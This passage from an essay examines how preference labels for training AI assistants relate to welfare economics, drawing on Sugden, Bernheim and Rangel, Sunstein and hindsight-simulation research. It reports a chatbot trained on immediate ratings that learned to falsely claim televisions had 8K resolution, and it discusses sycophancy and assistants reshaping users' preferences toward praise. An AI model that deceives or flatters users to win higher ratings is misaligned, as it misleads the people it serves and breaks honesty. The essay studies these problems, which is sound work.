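The problem also outlasted the update. In May 2026 Willison quoted Anthropic as finding sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of the conversations about spirituality that it studied, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate elsewhere was lower. On both subjects, a user may wait years for a clear outcome, or never get one.

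### Asking again after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting labels from the user's later standpoint. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user would do after reading a response and what would happen next. The judge sees this simulated outcome before saying which response was better.

In their shopping example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot can see the specifications but she can't. Buying nothing is worth 0 to her, and buying a set without 8K is worth −1. Buying a set with 8K is worth the lowest price of any such set divided by the price she paid, so the cheapest one is worth 1. Suppose the chatbot praises the only set it recommends until she is 90 per cent sure that it has 8K. She expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so she prefers this response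 to an honest one that would have led her to buy nothing. Training on her label rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations.

A simulator that ignores the sales talk might put the chance of 8K at 20 per cent. The expected value is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the honest response scores higher. The true chance may be zero, in which case the simulator is also wrong, but the chatbot can't increase its error by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead. An error large enough to push the estimate over 50 per cent would still produce a bad label.

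A large language model played both the customer and the judge in training. As a chatbot learned from immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction kept rising while the true value of customers' purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When it learned from hindsight labels instead, satisfaction and true value rose together.

The researchers then recruited 200 people for 10 shopping scenarios and assigned half of them to each type of chatbot. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

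| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart while reading. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of the decision, so collecting more of them would not have exposed the problem.

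However, the design favours hindsight. The researchers set the requirement in advance, told buyers whether the product met it, and then scored the decision mostly by the same fact. Participants were also much the same people a few minutes later, with one more piece of information, because they hadn't taken a television home and lived with it. The experiment is good evidence that ignorance of outcomes distorts labels, but it doesn't test whether someone changed by months of living with a decision is a better judge of it.

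Measuring outcomes can also correct excessive pessimism. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more on a test the next day than people who practised without one. Lay forecasters had predicted the opposite. An annotator who shared the forecasters' view and tried to choose what would help a learner would have rated the more useful response lower.

### How far to trust the later user

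The woman with the sore calf eventually learns whether she had a clot, which is a strong reason to listen to her. On the view that preferences are evidence of welfare, true beliefs are one of the things that make them good evidence. But she learns only how her own case went, and good advice can still have a bad outcome.

Suppose that 5 in 100 people with her symptoms have a clot. Seeing a doctor lowers a person's welfare by 1 unit, and an untreated clot lowers it by 100. If everyone follows response B and treatment works, each person loses 1 unit. If everyone follows response A, 95 people lose nothing and 5 lose 100 units each, an average of 5 per person, so B is clearly the better advice. Yet if a developer asks all 100 afterwards which response would have served them better, the 95 with strained muscles will truthfully say A. A reward model fitted to these labels would score A higher by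 ln(95/5), or about 2.9 points, and the assistant would learn to tell people with possible clots to rest.

Asking more users doesn't help, because hindsight labels, like other preference labels, don't record how much better one response was than another. The shopping experiments largely avoided this danger because no purchase could be worse than −1. For medical advice, it would be better to show the judge the whole range of outcomes, including the 5 clots, than one outcome drawn at random. The standard would then be less like hindsight and more like what the user would prefer if she were fully informed.

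Some outcomes also remove people from the sample. For example, a user who died of a clot after following response A cannot rate it later.

Adaptation raises a different problem. Suppose the woman rests, the clot permanently damages her leg, and she gives up running. Two years later she swims every morning, has made friends at the pool and says she wouldn't change anything. Her contentment is real, and it would be arrogant to tell her she is mistaken about her own life, but it doesn't show that response A was good advice, because she might have been equally content with two healthy legs. The later user can also be too forgiving of past harm. If response B needlessly alarmed her and gave her a terrible night, she may shrug it off a month later, but that night still counts as part of her life.

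The AI's answer can sometimes shape how the user later judges it. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies made people more certain they were right. Someone who took such a reply to heart, never apologised and lost a friend may later conclude that the friend was not worth keeping. She would then rate the advice highly in hindsight, partly because it had persuaded her. Liang and colleagues keep the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said, but the rater still remembers the conversation. This hardly matters when the advice is about televisions, because whether a set has 8K is a matter of fact, but in a quarrel there may be no comparable fact to correct the user.

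The later user therefore seems to deserve more authority about what happened than about what was worth wanting. A developer could ask her separately whether the doctor found a clot and whether she is glad of the advice she got. Her first answer can correct a label given without knowing the outcome. But her values may have changed since she asked for advice, and anyone who thinks a person's own choice should settle the matter will want a reason for letting her second answer overrule the choice she had to make that afternoon.

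## Taking the chooser's own standpoint as final

The economist Robert Sugden holds that a person's choice should stand even if she would choose differently tomorrow. Sugden (2023) asks what justifies judging policies by whether they satisfy people's preferences if those preferences vary with things irrelevant to their interests. By his account, economists began to take this problem seriously only around 2000. Most behavioural economists reply that we should work out what people would prefer if they made no errors. Sugden doubts that such error-free preferences always exist. He replaces preference satisfaction with a standard based on what a person is free to choose.

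### Advice to the person who chooses

Welfare economists usually write as if advising a benevolent planner who weighs up everybody's lives from outside, a standpoint the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the view from nowhere. In *The behavioural economist and the social planner*, Sugden (2013) proposes that economists address the individual citizen instead. She has a view from somewhere, since she has her own life to lead and wants to know what an arrangement would do for her. Thoma (2020) places this proposal in the social contract tradition, which requires that rules be justifiable to each person who lives under them. On this view, an economist can defend a rule to a citizen only by appealing to her interests as she sees them.

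A planner considering the founder with the failing business plan wants to know whether founders' lives go better with reassurance or with blunt criticism. The founder herself is trying to decide what kind of assistant to sign up for, given that she can't predict what she will want from it next month.

Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this kind of problem to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 80 you will want to go on a cruise, pay for dementia care or leave your money to stray dogs. A financial adviser can still tell you, without judging what matters in your life, that a larger pension is better for you than a smaller one.

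### More options, whatever she prefers

Sugden turned this idea into a standard in *The opportunity criterion* (2004). A person's opportunity set contains everything she can choose from. One arrangement gives her more opportunity than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more that she might conceivably want. By this standard, more opportunity is better for her, whether or not her preferences are coherent.

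Suppose one assistant always reassures the founder, so her set is {A}, and another is always blunt, so her set is {B}. A third will do either if she asks, so her set is {A, B}. The criterion ranks the third assistant above the other two. This ranking doesn't require knowing whether she prefers A to B, or whether her preference would change with the wording. But the criterion can't rank {A} against {B}, because neither set contains the other.

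Economists often describe an inconsistent person as several selves with competing interests. On this view, giving the founder reassurance on Friday might harm the self who wanted criticism on Monday. Sugden instead imagines a "responsible agent" who regards all her future preferences as her own, including ones she can't foresee and wouldn't choose now. If she wants criticism on Monday and comfort on Friday, she is one person who had two opportunities and used both.

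Markets tend to provide this kind of opportunity. In the 2004 model, traders compete for profits by dealing with consumers who are not rational, and the resulting equilibrium satisfies the criterion. Roughly, if people would pay more for something than it costs to supply, somebody can profit by selling it to them, whether or not they wanted it yesterday.

### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein also appeal to people's own judgement. They recommend presenting options in ways that steer people without taking any option away, to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference and need help acting on it. In the second, they have a self-control problem that a nudge can help them overcome. In the third, they would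 be content with the result of either of two opposite nudges.

The last kind causes the trouble. In Sunstein's example, a patient called Thomas wants an operation when his doctor emphasizes its benefits, but not when the doctor emphasizes its risks. Sunstein says that Thomas will be happy with his decision either way. Sugden points out in a reply that this may not last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas could read a medical website that focuses on the risks, and wish he had refused. His judgement about what makes him better off changes with the frame, so the doctor can't use it to choose a frame.

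The founder's case has the same structure. She may press thumbs-up after reassurance because she feels relieved, or after criticism because she finds it useful. A developer who asks only whether she considers herself better off gets a yes in both cases.

Sunstein accepts that in such cases "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into how well people's lives go. Sugden replies that *Nudge* usually conducts this inquiry by trying to reconstruct what an error-free chooser would want, an idea he thinks has no basis in psychology. Sugden seems right that "as judged by themselves" can't settle Thomas's case, but his own criterion doesn't settle it either. Thomas can accept or refuse the operation under either description, so his opportunities are the same, and the doctor still has to choose what to mention first.

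### The case for taking labels as given

Sugden writes about markets and public policy, and the argument he makes there doesn't mention preference labels. But someone could use his ideas to argue that developers should train on labels as they find them:

- People have authority over their own good.
- Often no context-free preference lies behind their choices.
- Anyone who corrects a choice therefore puts their own judgement in place of the chooser's.

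Authority over one's own good could mean expertise or a right. The claim to expertise is often false, since the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment could hardly tell a chatbot that misled them from one that didn't. Sugden's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because he defends something closer to a right to run one's own life, which people keep even when they choose badly. However, the annotator who labels the founder's responses isn't making a choice about her own life. If the developer treats the annotator's label as final, the annotator gains authority over the founder. So even if the claim about authority is entirely correct, it supports deferring only to users.

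In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden says that a sovereign "does not report a preference to some ethical observer", who then decides how much weight to give it. She expresses her will and her subjects obey. A preference label is such a report, and the developer decides how much weight to give it. The annotator doesn't receive the response she picks, and she pays nothing for it. On Sugden's view, labels therefore lack most of what makes a consumer's choice worth respecting. This is true even of a thumbs-up, which a user gives after she has received the answer.

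How often people lack a context-free preference is an empirical question. Sugden suspects that context-dependence "goes all the way down", so that momentary cues affect a person's sense of what matters in life just as they affect her choice of groceries. But he agrees with Sunstein that some people have settled preferences and only need information or a reminder. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, thinks that inconsistency is rarely widespread enough to stop economists from reconstructing an informed preference. The experiments on preference labels don't yet show who is right about AI responses, because most of them don't separate the effects of framing from ordinary noise.

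Where Sugden's suspicion is correct, labels are harder to use. If the same annotators choose A under one question and B under another, and have no more settled preference behind either choice, then respecting both choices puts A above B and B above A, which isn't a ranking. Sugden can accept this because he never wanted a ranking, but a developer needs one to fit a reward model.

The objection that correction replaces the chooser's judgement applies well to Thomas, because anyone who overrules one of his decisions must have a view about how much the risks should count. It applies less well to plain mistakes of fact. Telling a customer that a television lacks 8K resolution does not replace her judgement about what she wants from one. Sugden himself concedes that it may be unobjectionable to correct the choice of someone who has forgotten which of two boxes holds which fruit.

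A developer who leaves the labels uncorrected still imposes a view about the founder's good, though by accident. Whether the reward model scores A or B higher for the founder depends on how many labels came from each question, and somebody at the company or a supplier set that proportion.

### From a market to one assistant

Training an assistant on a single set of scores pushes it towards one kind of answer for everyone, whereas a town can support both a supermarket and a shop for unusual cheeses. Suppose that 65 of 100 users want reassurance when they ask about a business plan, and 35 want blunt criticism. If the developer trains towards the majority's choice, 35 people get a style they didn't want. Letting users choose the style means all 100 can have the one they want at that moment, and the developer doesn't have to decide which is better.

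The opportunity criterion clearly supports the second arrangement, since {A, B} contains both {A} and {B}. It does not support any particular label. On this reading, Sugden's view supports giving users control of their assistants much more than it supports treating reward scores as a measure of welfare.

Labels would still be useful, because an assistant has to learn what "be blunt" means and annotators can judge whether a response did what the user asked. Nobody would have to read those judgments as claims about what is good for the founder. Annotators could still disagree about what counts as blunt, but they would be trying to judge what the founder asked for.

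Even when users can adjust an assistant, the developer must choose its default settings, which most users will probably never open. Defaults can matter a great deal even when they change nobody's options, as they did in the savings plans that Beshears and colleagues studied. Under the opportunity criterion, an assistant that reassures by default is no better or worse than one that is blunt by default, as long as users can switch. The developer therefore needs some other standard for users who never switch, which reopens the dispute over labels.

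Some critics say that having options available isn't enough. *Taking psychology seriously* argues that Sugden's criterion is progress, but that people also need the capabilities to act as agents. A founder who doesn't realise that the assistant is flattering her has little use for a setting that turns flattery off. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, extend the criterion so that one situation is better than another if people are aware of more of the contexts in which they could face a choice. For Thomas, this would mean seeing both the benefits and the risks before he decides. The extension is sensible, but it leaves open what to do if he still wavers after seeing both.

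Other people's interests also limit the case for user control. Sugden's criterion covers what a person might do with the things she is entitled to. When a user asks for help with an angry letter to a friend, the friend has interests too, and no setting on the user's assistant gives the friend a choice. The case for user control is strongest where the consequences fall mostly on the user, such as when she chooses how harshly the assistant should judge her own business plan.

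### People who want to bind themselves

Suppose the founder knows that she will be tempted to ask for comfort. On Monday she tells the assistant to refuse to reassure her until she has signed or rejected a lease, however much she begs. On Friday, before she has decided, she begs for reassurance. The assistant must either deny her an option she now wants or make Monday's instruction worthless.

Schubert (2015), in an article also called *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, argues that Sugden's standard fails here because it rests on the assumption that people who are unsure of their future preferences will dismiss any self-constraint, and he doubts that such a person is a convincing role model. In Sugden's formal work, an opportunity to restrict one's later opportunities has zero value, so an assistant that offered the founder Monday's lock would be no better for her than one that didn't.

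Sugden replies that trusting one's future self doesn't mean endorsing unexamined urges, because by Friday the founder may have thought carefully about what she has reason to do. He also asks, as a matter of public policy, whether anyone should enforce a person's earlier wish against her later one. Markets can't be relied on to enforce the earlier wish, because she can buy a lock if she wants one, but she can also buy a way out of it. The founder could open a rival assistant on Friday and get her reassurance there, unless somebody banned that transaction.

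He concedes that some people do want constraints that others enforce, for example against addictive products, and that they needn't be irresponsible. But he thinks these cases are exceptional. To gauge how common they are, he suggests looking at how many people use tools openly described as self-constraint. He cites a news item about a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" lets gamblers lock themselves out for a fixed period. Gamblers were locking about 3,000 accounts a week.

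That is only about 0.1 per cent of users each week, but over a year it adds up to 156,000 lockings, or nearly 6 per cent of users if nobody locked an account twice. The article's headline also reported the firm's complaint that the button was hurting its profits. A small group can account for much of the gambling, and they may be the people for whom the constraint matters most. Fumagalli says that people often rely on self-constraint and that these cases look far from exceptional.

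Schubert's alternative is to ask whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden objects that most people doing their weekly shopping would rather have a well-stocked supermarket than a small shop full of things they have never tasted. This seems right about groceries, but less obviously right about an assistant that someone consults every day about her work and relationships. There, learning to want honest criticism could matter more than getting the reply she already likes. But she could also learn this under Sugden's criterion, as long as honest criticism is among the options.

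A temporary lock seems a reasonable amendment for the founder. She could choose on Monday to make the setting unavailable for a week, as the gamblers do. The opportunity criterion, read strictly, assigns no value to this option, although Sugden allows that the criterion may need amending for self-constraint.

### Measuring and valuing options

Fumagalli raises a more general difficulty. The criterion compares two sets of options only if one contains the other, which isn't the case in most real choices. If a developer can maintain only one assistant, it must choose between {A} and {B}, and the criterion can't rank them. Sugden's pension example avoids the problem because a larger pension can buy everything a smaller one can. Advice is different, since a founder can't convert a reassuring answer into a blunt one.

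Counting options doesn't help much in measuring opportunity. An assistant with twenty slightly different ways of praising a plan offers more options than one that can either praise or criticise it, but few people would say it gives them more choice. To explain why, we have to say that praise and criticism differ in a way that matters. Fumagalli argues that it is hard to measure such differences without asking what people prefer, but Sugden wanted to define opportunity independently of preferences. He replies that we should accept that opportunity can't be measured, and that we can evaluate a policy without listing every option it creates. That may be enough to defend markets in general, but it doesn't much help someone deciding which two settings to build.

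More options can also make people worse off. Suppose two job applicants can ask an assistant to exaggerate their experience in a cover letter. If both write honestly, each gets a benefit of 3. If one exaggerates, she gets 4 and the honest applicant gets 1. If both exaggerate, employers discount everything they read and each gets 2. Each applicant does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so both exaggerate and get 2 instead of the 3 they got before the assistant offered this option. Fumagalli cites this kind of situation, a prisoner's dilemma, along with addiction and the effort of deciding.

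Sugden is sceptical of the objection that more options make deciding harder. In one experiment, shoppers at a tasting booth were less likely to buy jam when the booth displayed 24 kinds instead of 6, but he notes that later research did not replicate the result and that Walmart and Amazon do well by offering enormous ranges. The prisoner's dilemma is a stronger objection. His theory values a group's opportunity to do whatever all its members want, so the two applicants could agree to write honestly, but strangers applying for the same job are unlikely to reach such an agreement.

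Fumagalli also asks why anyone should favour the self who acts over the self who plans or reflects, when the planning self's choices often serve the person better. Sugden could answer that he claims only that nobody else has the standing to overrule the acting self, not that she chooses better. That is a reason not to interfere with people's choices, but it concerns liberty rather than welfare, and it leaves open whether reassurance is good for the founder.

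Money also matters, because people in a market get what they want and are willing to pay for. If a developer reserved the blunt setting for subscribers and gave everyone else reassurance, the criterion would count the subscribers' extra option as a benefit. It would leave out the unfairness because, as Fumagalli observes, Sugden's approach starts from the existing distribution of resources.

### An assistant that changes the chooser

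We have assumed so far that the assistant did not shape the founder's preferences. But months of its daily praise could give her a taste for praise. She would then sincerely rate reassurance highly, and a developer who deferred to her would be deferring to a preference that the assistant helped create.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes Carroll and colleagues' formal framework for this problem. In a standard Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, the AI's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each outcome. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's reward function is part of the state. An action can therefore change both what happens and the standard by which the person will judge it.

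The numbers below are an invented example. Each entry gives the value of a policy compared with giving no advice.

| What the assistant does | By the founder's present preferences | By the preferences that praise would give her |
|---|---|---|
| Praises every plan | −2 | +3 |
| Criticises bluntly | +2 | −1 |
| Only corrects her arithmetic | +1 | +1 |
| Gives no advice | 0 | 0 |

She should get blunt criticism if we go by her present preferences, but praise if we go by her later ones. An assistant that learns from her later ratings has an incentive to praise her, because praise turns her into someone who gives high ratings. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues show that every existing method of alignment implicitly favours some moment in a person's history. Imitating a person's behaviour favours her early preferences, RLHF favours her evaluations after the interaction, and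 recommender systems favour her immediate engagement.

Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under each of the reward functions. In the example, the rule forbids both praise and blunt criticism but allows the assistant to correct the founder's arithmetic or stay silent. Silence always passes because it is the inaction that other policies are compared with, and Kanwal and Tran worry that in practice the rule would often leave silence as the only option. An assistant that helps only when no possible change of mind could make the help unwelcome would avoid the charge of manipulation, but it would be of little use.

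Sugden's criterion has the opposite weakness. If the assistant gives the founder a taste for praise but leaves the blunt setting in the menu, she has lost no options, so by this criterion she hasn't been harmed. A responsible agent would also accept her new preference as her own, even if she wouldn't have wanted it beforehand. Sugden does mention people who choose to cultivate the preferences they want to have, and a taste someone cultivated seems different from one that a product gave her, but his criterion doesn't distinguish between them. Advertising raises the same worry about markets, although an advertisement doesn't adapt to one person's replies every day for months.

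Kanwal and Tran propose to regulate this influence, since they think it is neither avoidable nor always bad. In their sketch, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole course of interaction, but only within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values. If D is the amount of conflict at time t, the total must stay below a tolerance ε:

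D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

The factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later conflicts less weight. If γ is 0.9 and the successive conflicts are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.081, or about 0.85. The policy would be permitted under a tolerance of 1 but not under a tolerance of 0.8.

Another limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't reject how things went. This alone wouldn't stop the flattering assistant, because the founder would be looking back with the preferences it gave her. Kanwal and Tran therefore add further constraints, including limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. These seem to address the right danger, but somebody has to define manipulation, measure the conflict and set the tolerance. If the developer does this, the developer's judgement again replaces the founder's. If the founder does, she may choose a different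 limit depending on whether the assistant asks how much she wants to be challenged or how much distress she is willing to put up with.

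## Counting only some of a person's choices

A developer could decide which labels to trust and rank responses only where those labels agree. This avoids both accepting every label and overruling annotators whenever the developer disagrees with them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed this approach for welfare economics in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Like Sugden, they want to respect people's choices, but they also want to rank what is better for a person, which Sugden gave up trying to do.

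### Choosing one option over another without exception

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person would ignore. This is close to Salant and Rubinstein's idea of a frame. The welfare-relevant domain is the set of choice situations that count as guidance. If the person never chooses y when x is available in that domain, Bernheim and Rangel say she unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, and they treat x as better for her. On their view, her choices can guide a planner simply because they are hers, so they don't claim that P* reveals a hidden preference.

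Bernheim and Rangel separate options from ancillary conditions by asking what would change if someone else made the decision for a person. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The founder likewise reads the same reassuring tone whoever selected response A, so tone belongs to the option too. A's place on the left of a labelling screen matters only to the person choosing, which makes it an ancillary condition. Seeing A beside B also seems to be an ancillary condition, unless the comparison reveals something that A left out. Bernheim and Rangel let the set of options depend on the information available to the chooser, so a revealing comparison may change the options. They accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

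Suppose an annotator compares response A, which reassures the founder, with response B, which is blunt, in five frames. She picks A when it is on the left, when it is on the right, when she is asked which is "better", and when she is asked which is "more helpful". In the fifth frame, at the end of a long shift with ten seconds to decide, she picks B. She has chosen each response while the other was available, so P* doesn't rank them, and it still wouldn't if she had picked A in 99 frames out of 100 and B in the other one.

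If the developer excludes the rushed frame, A ranks above B, because the person never picks B in any situation that counts. Keeping only the rushed frame, on the theory that first impressions are the most honest, would reverse the ranking. Adding frames to the domain can only remove rankings, so a developer who tests more wordings will usually reach fewer conclusions.

When people state amounts of money, even conflicting choices can put bounds on what something is worth to them. In 2016 Bernheim gave the example of a man with two football tickets who would never sell them for less than $50 and would always sell them for more than $60. Using them is therefore worth between $50 and $60 to him. Suppose a user would pay $3 to get response B instead of response A under one wording and $8 under another. Supplying B is worthwhile if it costs an extra $2 and wasteful if it costs an extra $10, but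 at $5 we can't tell from her answers. If she would pay $3 for B under one wording and $2 for A under the other, we can't even tell which response is better.

### Four frames against one

It may seem perverse to leave A and B unranked when the annotator picked A four times out of five. Bernheim defends this with a theorem. He sets three requirements for any relation W that ranks options by how good they are for a person:

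- W contains no cycles.
- If she never chooses y when x is available, W ranks x above y.
- If she chooses y from some set in the domain, W ranks nothing else in that set above y.

Only P* meets all three. The second requirement makes W include every ranking in P*. The third rules out any other ranking, because an extra ranking of x above y would imply that she was wrong to choose y when x was available. A majority count across frames breaks the third requirement, since it ranks A above B even though she once chose B. Bernheim's reason for the requirement is that the developer should already have removed every identifiable mistake from the domain. Anyone who later calls one of the remaining choices a mistake should have to say what went wrong.

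There is a good case for rejecting this requirement if the annotator has a settled preference. Suppose each frame independently has an 80 per cent chance of revealing it correctly. Four picks of A and one of B are then 64 times as likely if she prefers A as if she prefers B, and it would be odd to ignore such evidence. Bernheim doubts that people usually have such preferences and thinks they mostly construct them when they have to choose. If he is right, there is no settled preference for the frames to reveal. A majority also depends on how the developer counts frames. The developer could turn a four-to-one majority for A into a five-to-four majority for B by adding versions with nine, eight, seven and six seconds to decide.

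### Why P* has no cycles, and why pairs are not enough

A ranking with a cycle is useless for picking the best response. If A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, then whichever response the assistant gives, another would have been better. Bernheim and Rangel rule out such cycles by assuming that the domain includes every finite set of options in at least one frame, and that the person always chooses something.

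To prove this, suppose P* contains the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A. By the first assumption, the domain includes a situation in which she chooses from all three, and by the second, she picks one of them.

- She can't pick A, because C is available and she never picks A when it is.
- She can't pick B, because A is available.
- She can't pick C, because B is available.

This contradicts the assumption that she picks something, so the cycle can't exist. The same argument works for a cycle of any length if we consider her choice from the set of all its members.

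A dataset made only of pairs does not meet the first assumption, because it contains no choices among three responses. An annotator might judge responses by warmth, detail and clarity, and pick whichever is better on two of the three.

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A | B | C |
| Detail | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

She picks A over B for its warmth and clarity, B over C for its warmth and detail, and C over A for its detail and clarity. If she does this in every frame, P* contains a cycle, although she never contradicts herself about any pair. If each pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model would give all three responses the same score, so the scores would not reveal the cycle.

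A single choice from all three responses would break the cycle. If she picks A, then C no longer ranks above A, because she has chosen A while C was available. A still ranks above B, and B above C, but A does not rank above C, because she picks C when she sees only those two. P* can therefore be free of cycles without being transitive. A developer who asks annotators to rank several responses could keep each annotator's first choice from the whole set, instead of splitting the ranking into pairs and losing that information.

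### When "never" is too strict

Even careful annotators sometimes click on the wrong response. Suppose one of them picks A 98 per cent of the time in every frame and picks B only by accident. The chance that 100 of her labels include no B is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. Collecting more labels makes it more likely that a stray click will prevent any ranking of A and B, even though more labels normally make an estimate more precise.

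A natural fix is to rank x above y if a person is more likely to choose x than y in every situation that offers both. If an annotator picks A over B 80 per cent of the time in one frame and 60 per cent in another, A ranks above B. This ranking also has no cycles if the situations include choices among larger sets of options. In a choice from A, B and C, a cycle would require A to be likelier than B, B likelier than C and C likelier than A, which is impossible.

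However, the repair treats an annotator's less frequent choices as errors without showing what she misunderstood, which Bernheim's third requirement forbids. Adding a trivial option can also change the repair's results. If the developer adds a paraphrase that takes half of A's share, as in the earlier example, B can become more likely to be chosen than either version of A, and the repaired relation no longer ranks A above B. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide that a paraphrase is not a new option, which is another judgement that can't be derived from the labels.

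### What makes a choice a mistake

Bernheim wants a better reason for excluding the rushed frame than that a choice made in it looks foolish or conflicts with the person's other choices. If we identify mistakes by their conflict with a person's true preferences, and identify those preferences from her unmistaken choices, our reasoning is circular.

He first distinguishes direct judgements, which concern outcomes people want for their own sake, from indirect judgements about how to get them. In the case of the forgotten fruit boxes, which Sugden also discusses, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would rather have the apples in the red box. Her indirect judgement about the boxes is wrong, although her direct judgement about fruit is sound.

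For Bernheim, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to her, and would have chosen something else without that misunderstanding. The second condition matters because a person can misunderstand her options and still choose correctly. If Norma liked pears better than apples, her choice of the yellow box would not be a mistake.

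Regret alone doesn't prove a mistake. If Norma opens the box and says she wishes she had picked apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified the misunderstanding. Developers could also test people's knowledge directly. In one of Bernheim's examples, an investment of $10 that grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days pays about the same as a promise of $24 on the fifteenth day. Someone who values the two differently has responded to the description, but the difference doesn't show which valuation is mistaken. If they then fail a test on compound interest, that is a reason to discount their valuation of the investment and keep their valuation of the promise.

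Bernheim criticises a well-known study of sales tax by Chetty, Looney and Kroft for treating some choices as mistakes without showing what shoppers misunderstood. Shoppers bought less when the shelf price included tax than when the cashier added it. The researchers treated the purchases made without tax on the price tag as mistaken, but their own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Perhaps the tax-inclusive tag made shoppers think about handing money to the government, and so changed their judgement without correcting an error. The same criticism applies to a developer who excludes preference labels because "people choose badly when they are tired", unless the developer can show what the tired annotators failed to understand.

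### Unread text, undetected falsehoods and flattery

Bernheim's standard for excluding a choice is easiest to meet when the annotator didn't read part of the text. Suppose two long responses, A and B, explain a lease, and only B mentions, in its last paragraph, a clause that lets the tenant leave early. The annotator picks A, but a record of her scrolling shows that she never reached that paragraph, so she missed information that was available to her. The developer can show her the paragraph and ask again. If she switches to B, the first label was a mistake and the developer should exclude it. If she sticks with A, perhaps because B is otherwise confusing, the developer has no reason to exclude her choice.

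An undetected falsehood is harder to classify. Suppose response A says that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, and the annotator can't see the specifications. Her choice fits the information she has, so she has made no mistake on a strict reading of Bernheim's definition. But he also says that only direct judgements and correctly informed indirect ones deserve deference, and hers is not correctly informed. The second principle seems the better guide, because the false claim will harm a user who buys the television, however reasonable the annotator was. The developer should check the facts, give them to the annotator and count the label she gives afterwards. This works only for claims that somebody can check.

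Bernheim's test removes flattery that deceives people, but not flattery they knowingly enjoy. If praise convinces the founder that a losing plan will make money, she has misunderstood her prospects. The developer could ask her to estimate next year's income after reading each response, show her the correct sums and let her choose again. But she may understand the sums and still want kindness this evening. Bernheim would count that as a direct judgement about what is worth having, and a developer who excluded it would be substituting its own taste for hers. Praise might also leave her beliefs unchanged but make comfort seem more important than it did an hour earlier. On Bernheim's account, her choices before and after may both deserve deference, in which case P* won't rank the responses.

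Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, raises two objections to this deference. The first is that regulators almost always deal with indirect judgements. This seems at least as true of labels, since hardly anyone wants advice about a lease for its own sake. Bernheim agrees that most observed choices are indirect, but replies that research has found errors only in limited areas and doesn't show that all reasoning is defective. That reply is less reassuring when annotators compare answers on subjects they don't know well.

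Sunstein's other objection is that people may want things that make their lives go worse even when they understand the consequences. He would normally defer to informed choices about a person's own life, but let strong evidence about welfare override them, for example when someone risks an early death for very little in return. Bernheim allows no such override, because he sees disagreement with someone's direct judgement as only a difference of opinion about what makes a good life. His restraint seems right for the founder who wants an evening of kindness, but it is harder to defend for a user who knowingly asks for reassurance instead of treatment for a serious illness.

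### When conflicting choices remain

Even after careful exclusions, an annotator may understand both responses and still pick A in one frame and B in another. In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) set out four principles that help explain why this is such a problem.

- **Normative individualism:** one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in all of them.
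- **Choice context-independence:** she makes the same choice in every context.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for her is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in each context, the option she chooses is the better one for her.

If her choices never vary, the first two principles imply the other two. Once they vary, the last two, consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence, conflict. Under consumer sovereignty, A is better for her in one frame and B is better in the other, while normative context-independence requires the same option to be better in both. Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty and gives up a stable ranking. Behavioural paternalists such as Thaler and Sunstein keep the stable ranking and accept that some choices are errors. A developer who fits one score to each response has also chosen a stable ranking, perhaps without noticing.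 Normative individualism doesn't help to choose between A and B, since she picks each in one of the frames.

Bernheim and Rangel keep conflicting choices in the domain and avoid a clash between the four principles by leaving the options unranked. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev say that Bernheim and Rangel preserve all four by restricting the domain to choices that don't conflict, but this describes only the easy cases. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev are right that the approach gives no verdict where choices vary a great deal, which is where a developer most needs one.

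### Learning from the people who don't switch

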